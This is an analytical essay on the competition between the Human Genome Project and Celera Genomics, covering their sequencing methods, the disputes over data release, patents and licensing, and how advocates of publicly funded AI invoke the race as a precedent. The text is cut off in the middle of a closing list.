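# The Human Genome Project's race with Celera as a precedent for public AI

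## How the public project and Celera came to compete, and how the race ended

From 1998 to 2000, two groups competed to read the human genome, the complete set of DNA that a person inherits. The Human Genome Project (HGP), an international effort funded by governments and a British charity, gave its data away. Celera Genomics, a company led by the biologist Craig Venter, planned to sell access to its data. Some advocates of public AI, meaning AI systems or infrastructure that public bodies fund, provide and govern for general benefit, cite the contest as evidence that a public effort can keep pace with a private one and stop it from owning a basic resource. They want a public option in AI, a publicly provided service that competes with private ones.

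### Two ways to read a genome

DNA is a long chain of four chemical units, written as the letters A, C, G and T. A human genome has about 3 billion of these letters, and sequencing it means working out their order. No machine in the 1990s could read the whole chain from end to end. Each chemical reaction gave only 500 to 750 letters, according to Venter, Adams and colleagues in *The Sequence of the Human Genome* (2001), Celera's own account of its work. Laboratories therefore broke DNA into random overlapping fragments, read those, and used a computer to join the fragments whose ends matched. Both sides used this technique, called shotgun sequencing, but they disagreed about how large a piece of DNA they could safely break up at once.

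Repeated sequences make human DNA difficult to assemble from fragments. Sulston (2002) explained in *Rivals*, a chapter of his memoir, that they make up about half of human DNA, compared with about 2 percent of a typical bacterium's. A fragment from a repeat matches many other fragments, so a computer can easily join two that come from different chromosomes.

John Sulston directed the Sanger Centre near Cambridge, the largest British laboratory in the Human Genome Project (HGP). The Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, paid for its work. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy had formally begun the project in 1990 on a 15-year plan. France, Germany, Japan and China ran smaller centres. Under the Bermuda Principles of 1996, the partners released sequence within about a day of assembling it.

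HGP laboratories mapped the genome before sequencing it. They cut it into pieces of about 150,000 letters, grew copies of each piece in bacteria, and used chemical "fingerprints" to find which pieces overlapped. From this map they chose a set of pieces that overlapped only slightly, broke each one into fragments of about 2,000 letters, and assembled it separately. Because each batch contained fragments from only one piece, the computer could not wrongly join them to a repeat of the same sequence on another chromosome. Finally, they closed gaps and corrected errors by hand until fewer than one letter in 10,000 was wrong, a slow process called "finishing".

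Celera proposed to skip the map and break up the whole genome at once. Venter's earlier institute had read a bacterium of 1.8 million letters this way in 1995. The human version, as Venter and colleagues described it, went as follows:

1. Technicians broke DNA from five donors into fragments of about 2,000, 10,000 and 50,000 letters.
2. Machines read some 500 letters from both ends of each fragment. Each pair of reads therefore lay a known distance apart in the genome.
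3. A computer compared every read with every other, looking for overlaps of at least 40 letters with no more than 6 percent of them different.
4. The program merged reads wherever no rival match existed, which produced continuous stretches called contigs. If far too many reads piled up in one stretch, it treated the stretch as a probable repeat and held it back.
5. Where at least two pairs of reads agreed on the distance and direction between two contigs, the program linked them. The result was a scaffold, a chain of contigs in the right order with gaps of roughly known size.
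6. The program filled what gaps it could, and the team placed the scaffolds on chromosomes with the help of existing maps.

The paired reads matter because a pair can span a repeat that no single read could cross. The geneticist James Weber and the computer scientist Gene Myers had urged the HGP to use the method in 1996 and 1997, but the project's scientists turned them down. The scientists accepted that it would yield plenty of sequence. According to Waterston, Lander and Sulston in *On the sequencing of the human genome* (2002), they worried about the cost of turning the result into a finished reference. Myers later went to work for Celera.

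### The race

On 8 May 1998 Venter told the heads of the NIH and its genome institute that a new company would sequence the human genome in three years. Perkin-Elmer, whose subsidiary made the sequencing machines that almost every genome laboratory used, was providing $300 million or more and 230 machines of a faster type. The press compared Venter's target of 2001 with the HGP's target of 2005, although the HGP had promised a finished sequence and Venter did not plan to close the gaps. The HGP was halfway through its schedule with 3 percent of the genome finished (13 percent counting unfinished stretches), and Venter suggested that it leave the human genome to him and sequence the mouse genome instead. Francis Collins, who led the NIH's genome institute, feared that a Republican Congress would find this persuasive.

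The Wellcome Trust in London responded first. On 13 May its governors doubled the Sanger Centre's funding for human sequencing so it could sequence a third of the genome instead of a sixth. Sulston had prepared the request months before anyone had heard of Celera, and he scrawled a line about the new company at the bottom of his only slide. Two days later, he and a Trust official announced the grant to a standing ovation at the genome scientists' annual meeting at Cold Spring Harbor, New York. Robert Waterston, who ran the project's large centre in St. Louis, thought the grant let the NIH "stand up a little straighter".

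A congressional subcommittee heard testimony in June. Maynard Olson, a geneticist at the University of Washington, predicted that Celera's method would leave 100,000 serious gaps. Collins warned that business pressure might lead the company to weaken its promise to release data every three months. The subcommittee did not turn against the HGP. In September 1998, Collins published a new timetable that called for a rough draft covering more than 90 percent of the genome by 2001 and the finished sequence in 2003, two years earlier than planned.

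That timetable lasted six months. In February 1999 the leaders of the five largest centres met in Houston, where Collins proposed finishing the draft in little more than a year. Waterston doubted it could be done and feared that the finished sequence would suffer. Sulston wrote in *Playing Politics* (2002), another chapter of the memoir, that his support settled the matter. He argued that early release would help biologists and keep the raw sequence from being patented. The new target was spring 2000. Smaller centres in the United States, Germany and Japan learned of it from the announcement, and some were bitter because they had fought their own governments for a project that five laboratories now ran. Those five also had to re-equip, and most bought the new machines at $300,000 each from Perkin-Elmer, Celera's parent company, which was thus selling equipment to both sides.

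Celera changed its plans too. In 1999 it tested its method on the fruit fly with a publicly funded group at Berkeley, and on 8 September it began reading human DNA. Venter had planned to read each position ten times on average, but he settled for about five and added the HGP's published data. Venter and colleagues said they did this because the fly genome had assembled well with less than tenfold coverage and the public effort had changed dramatically since 1998. They also dropped the quarterly releases, saying they had no interim assemblies to release.

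Throughout this period the rivals tried to work together. Venter and Collins discussed an agreement from January 1999. Eric Lander, head of the genome centre at the Whitehead Institute, exchanged e-mails with Venter for months and drafted a statement of shared principles, under which the two sides would merge their data, publish jointly and make the result free to all. The two sides met on 29 December 1999. Tony White, Perkin-Elmer's chief executive, wanted to bar other companies from commercial use of the merged data for three to five years, but Collins would accept no more than one year. The public negotiators set out the disagreement in a confidential letter of 28 February 2000 with a deadline of 6 March, and the Wellcome Trust gave the letter to the press the day before the deadline. Venter and White were furious, and the talks ended.

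Sulston is a partisan witness who opposed a deal from the start. But the drafts and letter he described show real attempts at a merger, and Celera's scientists also remembered cooperation. In *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome* (2002), Myers, Sutton and colleagues attributed the eventual joint announcement to long discussions between the two sides.

Those discussions resumed because President Clinton wanted the quarrel over. He wrote in a note to his science adviser, "make these guys work together", and in May 2000 Ari Patrinos of the Department of Energy had Collins and Venter to his house for beer and pizza. They agreed on a joint announcement, simultaneous papers and a truce in the press. Officials picked 26 June because Clinton and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, both had the day free. Negotiators had arranged the tie that the two leaders celebrated. Sulston wrote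 that "nobody was really ready to announce". *Life Will Never Be the Same* (Strivens, 2000), a report on that May's Cold Spring Harbor meeting, put the public draft at 85 percent of the genome, and Sulston was unsure that it had reached 90 percent by 26 June. Celera completed its first assembly on 25 June.

The HGP and Celera published their papers in different journals in February 2001. The HGP's scientists had expected to publish alongside Celera in *Science*, but they went to *Nature* when *Science* let the company keep its data on its own website, under restrictions, instead of in the public database.

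### What "fivefold coverage" means

Much of the argument about who achieved what depends on coverage, the average number of times that reads span each position in the genome. Celera's 27.27 million reads averaged 543 letters, which gives 5.1-fold coverage of a genome of 2.9 billion letters.

An average of five reads per position still leaves some positions that no read touches. Suppose N reads of length L fall at random on a genome of length G. Each read misses a given position with probability 1 − L/G, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − L/G)^N, or very nearly e^(−NL/G). Since NL/G is the coverage, the share of positions missed is about e^(−coverage).

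| Coverage | Where the figure comes from | Share missed | Letters missed, of 2.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75-fold | Celera's reads in January 2000 | 17% | 500 million |
| 5.1-fold | Celera's reads in the 2001 paper | 0.6% | 17 million |
| 8-fold | Celera's reads plus public data | 0.03% | 1 million |
| 10-fold | Celera's original plan | 0.005% | 130,000 |

In a January 2000 press release, Celera announced that it had sequenced 81 percent of the genome, close to the 83 percent that the formula gives in the top row, and that with the public data it had 90 percent. The HGP had about half the genome at fourfold depth and in mapped pieces, while Celera's contribution to the rest was sparse reads that nobody could yet have assembled. Many readers nevertheless concluded that Celera had done nearly everything.

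The formula also gives the expected number of gaps. A gap occurs where a read ends and no other read continues the sequence, so the expected number is the number of reads times the same factor, or about 2,400 at tenfold coverage and about 165,000 at 5.1-fold. Venter had forecast fewer than 5,000 contigs at tenfold, which is consistent with gaps arising from chance alone. Olson had forecast 100,000 gaps because he assumed that assembly would also fail through problems the formula doesn't cover. Sulston later called Olson "spot-on", and Celera's whole-genome assembly did have 102,068 gaps. But that count supports Olson less than it appears to, because nobody ran the tenfold experiment on which he and Venter disagreed. Celera had stopped at half the planned coverage, where chance alone would leave more gaps than that, and had then added public data.

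Repeats still caused trouble, however. The same assembly contained only 89 percent of the euchromatic genome, the part that holds nearly all the genes, although by the formula eightfold coverage should miss almost nothing. The program had left out a quarter of its reads, many of them from repeats it could not place.

### Was Celera's sequence its own?

The formula also doesn't fit the eightfold figure, because it holds for reads that fall at random, and only Celera's 5.1-fold did. The other 2.9-fold came from sequence that the HGP had already assembled. Celera's computers cut that sequence into artificial reads of 550 letters, called "faux reads" in the paper, and ran them through the assembly program with the real ones. The stated purpose was to break up any errors in the public assemblies.

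Waterston, Lander and Sulston, who had led three of the HGP's five largest centres, criticised this step in March 2002. The artificial reads were evenly spaced, each overlapping the next by half its length, so they left no gaps and a program could put them back together. To test this, Waterston and colleagues cut up the finished sequence of chromosome 22 in three ways and reassembled it. They compared the results by finding the length for which contigs that long or longer contained half of the sequence.

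- Evenly spaced reads at twofold coverage gave 421,000 letters.
- Random reads at twofold coverage gave about 2,000.
- Random reads at fivefold coverage, roughly what Celera had collected, gave 11,000.

This evidence suggested that the small, tidy portion of public data could carry more information about the order of the genome than all of Celera's own reads. They added that Celera had used the HGP's maps to place its scaffolds on chromosomes. For a second assembly, on which it based all its biological analysis, Celera had sorted the reads by the HGP's mapped pieces before assembling them. Celera had not published an assembly made only from its own data. They concluded that Celera's paper neither tested the whole-genome method nor offered an independent sequence, though they acknowledged that the method might well work.

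Myers and his colleagues at Celera replied the next month that chromosome 22 was a poor test because it was finished and made up about 1 percent of the genome. Celera had actually cut up 677,708 separate public contigs, most of them rough and some of them wrong. Myers's team repeated the experiment with Celera's own program. Chromosome 22 alone reassembled very well as long as overlaps had to match exactly. Once they allowed for reading errors and mixed in the rest of the public data, the same measure of contig length fell to 20,400 letters for chromosome 22 and 6,800 for the public data as a whole. They said the long-range order came from Celera's paired reads, and the results supported this. Half of Celera's sequence lay in scaffolds longer than 3.56 million letters, while half of the HGP's lay in scaffolds shorter than 0.27 million. The team conceded that neither of Celera's assemblies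 was a completely "pure" use of the whole-genome method.

The reply seriously weakens the claim that the public data reassembled itself, and Sulston accepted in *In the Open* (2002), a later chapter of the memoir, that some of the information would have been lost at that step. But it does not show that Celera's sequence was independent, because Celera's program had also filled gaps directly with assembled public sequence, and placing the scaffolds still relied on public maps. The sequence Celera published in 2001 was a joint product, in which the company supplied most of the long-range order and the HGP supplied sequence, gap-filling and a map.

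Celera made an assembly in 2001 from its own 27 million reads, which bears on whether it could have managed alone. It did not publish this assembly until 2004, in *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies*. By then, the HGP had a nearly complete sequence to check it against.

### Who won, and did the race speed things up?

Celera worked faster. It started reading human DNA almost nine years after the HGP began, took nine months with about 65 production staff, and had a draft on the same day as the public project, with better long-range order. The race was therefore close to a draw on speed, though the HGP's open data helped Celera keep up. The HGP's case is that the race was about control of the sequence, which it won. Sulston quoted Lander's verdict that "the good guys won", by which Lander meant that the sequence was in the public domain and no company could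 control access to it. The HGP also finished the sequence in 2003, which Celera had never planned to do.

Opinions differ more sharply on whether Celera made the public project faster. In *Exuberant innovation*, a study of the HGP's funding, Gisler, Sornette and Woodard (2010) concluded that competition significantly shortened the project and lowered its cost. Sulston thought that Celera had made "little or no difference" to the date of the finished sequence. He pointed out that his own laboratory, Sanger, had undertaken in 1996 to finish a sixth of the genome by 2002 and had done so by May 2001, despite the disruption caused by the draft. He reasoned that the other large centres would never have let Sanger pull ahead.

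Celera's effect on the draft is hard to dispute. The HGP had no plan for a draft when Celera appeared, adopted one within months and then brought it forward by about a year. Sulston credited Celera for the draft's formal announcement in 2000. Celera's effect on the finishing date is less clear. The target moved from 2005 to 2003 in the four months after Venter's announcement, but Celera may not have caused the change, because the Wellcome Trust was already preparing its larger grant. Sulston also assumes that, without Celera, "a bit more funding would have come through". He may be right, but in May 1998 his colleagues feared losing the funding they had, and a visible rival gave the NIH and the Trust a reason to spend more and sooner. For the same reason, the race is unlikely to have saved the public side money, at least while it lasted. Celera probably brought the finished genome forward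 somewhat, but nobody can now measure by how much.

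## Free release against patents and subscriptions

Two years before Celera existed, the HGP had decided how to release its sequence data, so Celera had to plan its business around a competitor that gave the data away.

### The Bermuda rules

In February 1996 the Wellcome Trust sponsored a meeting in Bermuda, where the heads of the large sequencing laboratories agreed that all human sequence from their centres should be "freely available and in the public domain" and released within 24 hours. The American funders' previous policy, from 1992, had allowed laboratories six months. Laboratories sent their sequence to GenBank, the NIH's public database, or to one of two partner databases in Europe and Japan, and the three databases copied one another's new entries every day.

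*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the daily deadline to biologists who studied the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. In the 1970s and 1980s, several laboratories were mapping the worm's cells and genes, and they exchanged unpublished data to catch errors and coordinate the work. By 1995 computers had made daily exchange practical, and Sulston and Waterston, two leading members of the group, argued at Bermuda for adopting it across the whole human project.

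Some HGP scientists disliked the idea because they feared releasing unchecked data or losing credit for it. Several governments also wanted their own companies to benefit first. But the NIH and the Wellcome Trust together paid for 90 percent of the HGP's human sequencing, so the other countries had to adapt. Germany's research ministry had planned to give companies three months' advance access. It backed down when British and American scientists threatened to shut their German colleagues out, according to *Realities of data sharing using the genome wars as case study* (2013) by Barbara Jasny, the editor at *Science* who handled Celera's genome paper.

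The rules also had the political purpose of preventing patents. In 1991 and 1992 the NIH had applied for patents on 2,700 gene fragments that Venter, then an NIH scientist, had found with a fast new method. The drug industry's trade association and some academics objected. By 1997 the NIH's genome institute had reversed its position. It told the laboratories it funded that raw sequence with no known function was "inappropriate material for patent filing", and that it would watch for attempts to patent it.

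Anyone could download the public data, but several large centres expected other scientists to hold back any analysis of a whole genome until the centres had published their own. Jasny described years of quarrels about who could publish from the data.

### What Celera sold

Drug companies paid Celera between $5 million and $15 million a year, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 for each laboratory. Subscribers got sequence data before any public version appeared, along with software and annotations of where the genes lie and what they might do.

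Celera had little legal protection for this product. In 1991 the US Supreme Court had ruled that the names and numbers in a telephone directory are facts, which can't be copyrighted however much work went into collecting them. A genome sequence is also a list of facts. The European Union gave database makers 15 years of protection, but Congress passed nothing similar. A competitor with a copy of Celera's sequence could therefore have added its own annotation and sold the result. Jasny pointed out that this danger was real, because a rival company, Incyte, had been selling a database that included public sequence since at least 1996.

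Celera used contracts instead. Customers could not pass the data on, and anyone who wanted to use them commercially needed a licence.

The company also wanted patents. According to *The Bermuda Triangle*, Venter told Congress in 1998 that Celera would study and patent "a small subset of key genes" rather than claim large sets of gene fragments as the NIH had done. Celera filed provisional applications, which under US law hold a filing date for a year without examination. Most of its gene applications never became patents. The public side held patents too. In 2000, the legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg noted in *Genomics in the public domain* that the US government reportedly held more patents on DNA sequences than any private firm.

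Celera's promises about free access became weaker over time. After dropping the quarterly releases, the company still promised that the raw sequence would eventually be free, but Eisenberg found the timing and details unclear. She thought Celera had good reason to promise something, because it wanted recognition for being first and scientists don't credit claims they can't check.

### How free data undercut exclusive data

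Free release weakened Celera's position in two ways, through patent law and through the market. It worked roughly like this:

1. An HGP laboratory reads a stretch of DNA and posts it within a day. That leaves the laboratory almost no time to apply for a patent itself.
2. The posted sequence becomes prior art, the body of public knowledge that existed before a patent application. Anyone who discovers the same sequence later cannot claim it as new.
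3. Prior art also blocks claims to anything that it makes obvious, so a posted sequence can rule out some patents on later discoveries.
4. Celera's customers can now download that stretch for nothing. They will pay Celera only for sequence that the HGP has not reached, or for better tools.
5. The HGP reaches more of the genome every month, and a subscription is worth less.

Venter said that Celera's customers Amgen, Novartis and Pharmacia Upjohn had signed up "knowing damn well" that the data would be public in two years, because they didn't want to wait. The economist Heidi Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, calculated that when Celera published in 2001, it was the only source for 1,682 of the 27,882 genes known today, or 6 percent. For the other 94 percent, Celera was selling convenience and analysis. The HGP sequenced 1,047 of the 1,682 genes in 2002 and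 the remaining 635 in 2003.

### What free release could not stop

Free release did not prevent every patent on a gene. The HGP published DNA sequence mostly without identifying the genes in it or what they did. Eisenberg explained that, under US law at the time, someone who found a gene in the published sequence and worked out its function could still patent it. Prior art was therefore a good defence against companies that wanted to claim raw sequence in bulk, but gave little protection against those that had worked out what a gene did.

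The HGP's leaders knew this and did not object. Ari Patrinos of the Department of Energy told Congress in 1998 that later researchers might add enough value to a public sequence to earn a patent on it.

A more awkward problem was that free release helped Celera. A competitor that publishes nothing always knows at least as much as one that publishes everything. Eisenberg gave the example of a university and a company that have each sequenced a different part of the same gene, under a patent system that protects whole genes better than fragments. Once the university posts its part, the company can complete the gene and file a patent application that it could not have filed before, which is what the university wanted to prevent. Eisenberg concluded that the HGP had improved Celera's position in the race and possibly its patents as well.

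All the ways around this restricted access. The SNP Consortium, a group of 13 companies and the Wellcome Trust, was cataloguing single-letter differences between people's genomes. It filed patent applications that it intended to abandon. Under a US procedure of the time, these counted as prior art from the day of filing, even though outsiders couldn't read them until later. The consortium could therefore block other people's patents before releasing its data, but scientists had to wait about three months for the release.

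According to Limn's *the genomic open*, Tim Hubbard of the Sanger Centre looked into another option, a "copyleft" licence. Free-software programmers use such licences to let anyone use their work on condition that whatever people build from it stays equally free. Such a licence might have stopped Celera from absorbing public data into a private product. The HGP stayed with immediate and unconditional release. This was reasonable for a project meant mainly to help research, but it gave up some protection against patents.

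### The Clinton–Blair statement

Investors had trouble distinguishing raw sequence from genes. On 14 March 2000, nine days after merger talks between the two sides collapsed in public, the *Joint Statement by President Clinton and Prime Minister Tony Blair* (2000) called for "raw fundamental data" on the human genome to be free to scientists everywhere and praised the HGP for releasing its data. It also said that patents on "gene-based inventions" would be important for new medicines. The statement did not change the law, and Celera claimed in a press release to agree with all of it.

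Shares in biotechnology companies fell sharply anyway. BioCentury's *$10.4B knocked off genomics stocks* (2000) blamed media reports that had wrongly cited the White House press secretary as saying the Patent Office would no longer allow patents on individual genes. Lewis's *Clinton, Blair Stoke Debate on Gene Data* reported that Celera closed down 19 percent and Incyte 27 percent. The Nasdaq biotechnology index lost more than 12 percent.

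Some of that fall probably had other causes. CNNMoney (2000) reported the same day that investors were taking profits after a steep rise in biotechnology shares, and the wider Nasdaq had already dropped about 140 points the day before. Still, a call for free raw data should have hurt mainly the companies that sold databases. The much broader fall suggests that investors were counting on gene patents, which the two leaders had just endorsed.

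### The agreement with *Science* and the end of the subscriptions

Celera needed a journal to publish its genome, and journals expected authors to deposit DNA sequence in GenBank. Celera refused because any competitor could have copied it from there. In June 2000 it proposed that companies would have to pay to see any of the data, and academics could only search them on Celera's website. *Science* rejected this and negotiated until the winter.

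Under the final terms, academics could download the sequence for free after accepting a licence online. They could take only a million letters at a time without further permission, and could not redistribute them. Scientists at companies could look at the data for free if they signed an agreement to use them only for research. Jasny thought few companies could safely do so, because they might later struggle to prove that they had developed a product without Celera's data. In practice, companies had to buy a subscription or a licence.

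The strongest complaints came from scientists who analyse genomes by computer. Their work depends on combining data from many sources and publishing the result, which the terms did not allow. A committee of the US National Academies later concluded that journals should make no exceptions of this kind. It also acknowledged that companies had a problem, since the law did not protect their databases. Russo reported in *Data-Sharing Forum Attracts a Crowd* that by 2002 the editor of *Science*, Donald Kennedy, was calling the deal "an aberration", though he would not rule out another.

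Celera ended its subscriptions in 2005 and gave its human, rat and mouse data, 30 billion letters in all, to GenBank. Francis Collins said he would be surprised if any company tried to build a business on such a database again. Free competition from the HGP had limited how long Celera could charge for the sequence, but Agres reports in *Dueling Databases* that the company still made hundreds of millions of dollars from the business.

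### What Celera's control cost

The best evidence on whether Celera's restrictions did harm is Williams's 2013 study, which examined whether scientists and companies did less with a gene because Celera had controlled it for a year or two.

The genome race suited this question because both sides broke DNA up at random, so chance partly determined which of them reached a particular gene first. Celera's control of each gene also ended on a date that Celera did not choose, when the HGP sequenced the same gene. Williams compared the 1,682 Celera genes with 2,851 others that the HGP had first sequenced in 2001. For each gene, she counted the papers that connected it to a human trait or disease, and checked whether researchers had found such a connection. She also checked whether any laboratory in a large voluntary directory offered a diagnostic test based on the gene.

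| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of papers since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| At least a tentative link to a trait or disease | 40.1% | 56.3% |
| A well-established link | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

If the Celera genes had led to papers and diagnostic tests at the same rate as the others, there would have been about 1,400 more papers and 40 more tests. These raw figures exaggerate the effect, because some HGP scientists had gone looking for genes they already knew to be medically important, which left Celera with less interesting ones. Scientists had written less about the Celera genes even before 2001, which confirms this.

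To deal with the problem, Williams adjusted for earlier papers and for each gene's position in the genome, which made the gaps smaller but did not close them. She also followed individual genes over time. Papers on a gene increased in the first year after it became public and stayed at the higher level, so scientists had not just been saving up results until Celera's control ended.

Finally, she looked only at Celera genes and compared those that became public in 2002 with those that became public in 2003. Earlier papers did not predict which group a gene would fall into, so this comparison is the least likely of hers to reflect existing differences between the genes. The two groups soon had similar numbers of new papers per year, but in 2009 the genes released in 2003 were still less likely to have a known link to a trait or disease. The extra year of Celera's control seems to have set research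 on them back by about a year.

Williams estimated that Celera's control reduced later research and products by 20 to 30 percent, but her individual results vary more widely. After the adjustments, the shortfall was about 22 percent for diagnostic tests and 12 to 15 percent for papers. When she followed the same genes over time, the shortfall for papers was 45 percent. All of these results show a reduction, and an earlier study of patented laboratory mice found an effect of similar size.

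Williams suggested several reasons why such mild restrictions mattered, even though academics could use the data free of charge. A company that wanted a licence had to describe its idea to Celera, which was developing its own products and might copy it. Companies also tended to get licences after doing the research, when they had already spent their money and had little bargaining power. And academics were unsure what they had agreed to. One told Williams that she didn't know whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. Even experts read the terms differently. Williams wrote that any commercial use required a licence, while Jasny, who had been at *Science* during the negotiations, wrote that academics could commercialise their discoveries freely.

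Scientists who avoided Celera's genes may have worked on other genes instead, so the total loss to research may be smaller than the study's results imply. Williams also did not try to judge whether the world would have been better off without Celera. If the company sped up the sequencing of the whole genome by even a few months, that could outweigh the harm to research on 6 percent of the genes. She suggested that a government could have paid Celera a lump sum to make its data public.

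The 6 percent also gives some idea of what the HGP was worth. Celera's restrictions covered few genes, for two years at most, because the HGP had already released most genes and was about to release the rest. Without a public project, similar terms might have covered most of the genome for much longer. Nobody knows what terms Celera would have chosen, so Williams's estimate should not be scaled up to the whole genome.

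### Whether gene patents did the same harm

Williams measured the effect of contracts, but people often cite her study as if it were about patents. She could not match the genes in her study to patent records. At most, her results partly reflect concern that Celera might later obtain patents.

Gene patents outlasted the race by more than a decade. The US Supreme Court ended most of them in 2013, in a case against Myriad Genetics, which held patents on two genes linked to breast cancer. It ruled that isolating natural DNA does not make it patentable, although modified or synthetic DNA can be patented. Britain and the European Union still allow patents on isolated DNA, according to *Intellectual property issues for open science practices in genomic-related health research*. The HGP's prior art had not been able to end these patents. That took a change in the law, which applied only in the US.

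By then, gene patents may have been doing less damage than their critics believed. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, matched the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications to later research and commercial investment. Companies had tended to patent genes that were already valuable, so simply comparing patented and unpatented genes would have been misleading. Sampat and Williams corrected for this in two ways, one of which used differences in how readily patent examiners approve applications. They found that, on average, patents had no important effect on later work.

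This result is compatible with the finding about Celera, because a patent and a contract restrict different things. A patent puts the sequence on public record, so scientists can read it and start work, and many will not think about a licence unless they have something to sell. Celera's customers and readers had to accept its terms before they saw any data, and then could not share them or combine them freely with other data. Surveys of biomedical researchers also find that scientists change their plans when they can't get data or materials. Particular patents can still do serious harm that an average doesn't show, for example by leaving only one company able to offer a test.

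If this explanation is correct, the HGP's leaders were right to release their data daily but partly wrong about why it mattered. They worried a great deal about patents, which free release could only partly prevent and which seem to have done little harm on average. The larger benefit probably came from letting scientists use the sequence without asking for permission.

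## How advocates of public AI use the precedent

The race with Celera plays a fairly small part in the case for public AI. At least one advocate, Martin Goodson, built his whole argument on it, but others cite the HGP as an example of cooperation without discussing the rivalry. The most detailed plans for a public option rely mainly on other arguments.

### OpenAI in Celera's place

Goodson (2023), in *An AI for humanity*, the text of a talk to the European Commission, called for an international, publicly funded project to build open AI models. Goodson runs an AI start-up and used to chair the data science and AI section of Britain's Royal Statistical Society. In his comparison OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, takes Celera's place and the new project takes the HGP's. Step by step, the argument goes like this:

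1. In the 1990s Celera tried to gain commercial control of the human genome.
2. The HGP stopped it by sequencing the genome with public money and releasing the data free every day, although critics said a public project could not compete.
3. The public gained far more from this than it had spent.
4. Technology companies are now gaining similar control over AI. They trained their models on other people's knowledge without asking, and they sell access to the result.
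5. Existing open models will not prevent this. They are weaker than the best commercial model, and some of them come from companies such as Meta, which could change its mind about releasing them.
6. Governments should therefore fund an "AI for humanity" project, modelled on the HGP, to build open models that surpass the commercial ones.

Goodson dismissed the British government's plan to test companies' models for safety, comparing it to reducing the HGP to checking Celera's data for errors.

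The second premise gets the order of events wrong. The HGP and its daily release rule both predated Celera, but Goodson said that the HGP "resolved to sequence the human genome" and to release the data daily in order to stop Celera. This matters because in 1998 governments only had to defend and expand a project that already had laboratories, trained staff and an agreed policy. Goodson was asking governments to start a project when companies were already ahead, and the genome race is not an example of that.

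He also overstated what free release achieved when he said the HGP published its data before Celera "could patent any of it". A company that worked out what a published gene did could still apply for a patent.

Goodson's claim about the critics was better supported. Rose Miyatsu of the University of California, Santa Cruz, describes early opponents who thought much of the genome was "junk DNA" with little value. By 1998, Venter was suggesting that the HGP leave the human genome to him.

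The parallel between Celera and OpenAI is partly right. Both promised more openness than they delivered, and Celera dropped its quarterly data releases within about a year. But Celera was a business that had always planned to sell access, whereas OpenAI began as a nonprofit.

### The HGP as a model of cooperation

Lilian Coral, who heads the Open Technology Institute at the think tank New America, used the same history to argue for something closer to partnership. In *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration*, Coral (2024) objected to comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons, which she thought encouraged governments to hoard the technology. She preferred the HGP as a model because several countries had shared its work and results.

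Her article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review proposed that Congress pay for a national effort by universities, national laboratories and companies, linked to an international consortium. The effort would build an "open, public LLM", a large language model that civic institutions could use and help maintain. She also wanted a meeting like the one in Bermuda, where governments and industry would agree on rules for releasing new models and keeping them open. She accepted that the comparison was imperfect, because the HGP had a clear end point, which AI lacks, and companies had already released many of the important models.

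Coral described Celera's work as a "complementary industry-led program" and did not mention the race. The description fits the data better than the relationship between the two projects. Celera did build on the HGP's sequence, but the two sides were rivals and their merger talks failed.

The heads of the laboratories agreed to the Bermuda rules, though she wrote that governments had. The two main funders could enforce the agreement. A meeting of governments and AI companies would need some other source of pressure, since the companies pay for their own models.

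*An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023), a short paper by computer scientists, mentions the HGP only once, alongside the COVID-19 vaccines, to show that governments can bring organisations from many industries into a shared enterprise. This claim is about how governments place contracts and coordinate work, and it would hold even if Celera had never existed. Goodson complained that nobody was arguing strongly for shared AI models, but the paper lists several such calls, beginning with a 2019 *New York Times* article.

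### The $796 billion return

Goodson and Coral both cite a large economic return from the HGP. Coral wrote that Congress spent $3.8 billion on the project from 1988 to 2003 and that this helped produce $796 billion in economic impact, a return of more than 141 to 1. Goodson put the return at nearly $1 trillion on about $4 billion of spending but named no source.

Coral's numbers come from a 2011 study by Battelle, an American research organisation. The charitable foundation of Life Technologies, which sold sequencing equipment, paid for the study. Life Technologies had an interest in a large estimate. It was also linked to the race, because it was formed in a merger with Applied Biosystems, the Perkin-Elmer business that sold machines to both sides. Battelle's 2013 update raised the total to $965 billion, which is probably where Goodson got his figure.

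Battelle began with the money and jobs in the HGP, in related research and in the American genomics industry between 1988 and 2010. It then used an input-output model, a table of how much each industry buys from the others, to add the sales of suppliers and of the businesses where all these workers spent their wages. The $796 billion is the total over those 23 years. Battelle got the ratio of 141 by dividing that total by the HGP's cost in 2010 prices, about $5.6 billion. Dividing it by $3.8 billion would give 209.

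Economists often object that studies of this kind count economic activity as a benefit. A laboratory's wages and a supplier's sales raise the total, although somebody has to pay for them and most of the workers would otherwise have had other jobs. Almost any large project would appear to have a big impact under this method, even if it discovered nothing.

They also object that such studies don't estimate what would have happened without the HGP. The ratio includes the activity of a whole industry, part of which would have grown up anyway. Companies were selling sequence data in the 1990s, and somebody would eventually have sequenced the genome. Even Celera's subscription income would count towards the HGP's return.

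The total leaves out the value of better health, so the HGP may still have been an excellent investment. But Goodson's argument depends on how much the public gained by having free data instead of Celera's, and the $796 billion figure provides almost no evidence of that. Williams's study of the genes that Celera controlled is much better evidence.

### What a public option would consist of

The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued for public AI some months before Goodson, without mentioning the genome project. In *Build AI by the People, for the People* (2023), they called for the US government to fund and direct the development of language models that anyone, including a small business or charity, could use as the base for their own products. They pointed out that training a competitive model, which then cost more than $100 million, was well within a government's means.

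Some advocates of public AI considered a cheaper plan, in which the government would buy or license models from companies. They rejected it because the public still could not see in detail or control how the companies trained the models. They also did not trust nonprofit developers as an alternative, citing OpenAI as a nonprofit that had changed course without asking the public. They admitted that a public model might be worse than private ones and improve more slowly, but thought wider access would make up for this.

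How much of the supply chain the government should own is a point of disagreement. Schneier and Sanders would leave chips, data centres and most applications in private hands. Sitaraman and Pascal, in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), went further. Their public option has four parts:

- More data centres that the government owns.
- A public cloud service, running on public equipment, to train and host AI.
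- Public data, organised so that developers can train models on it.
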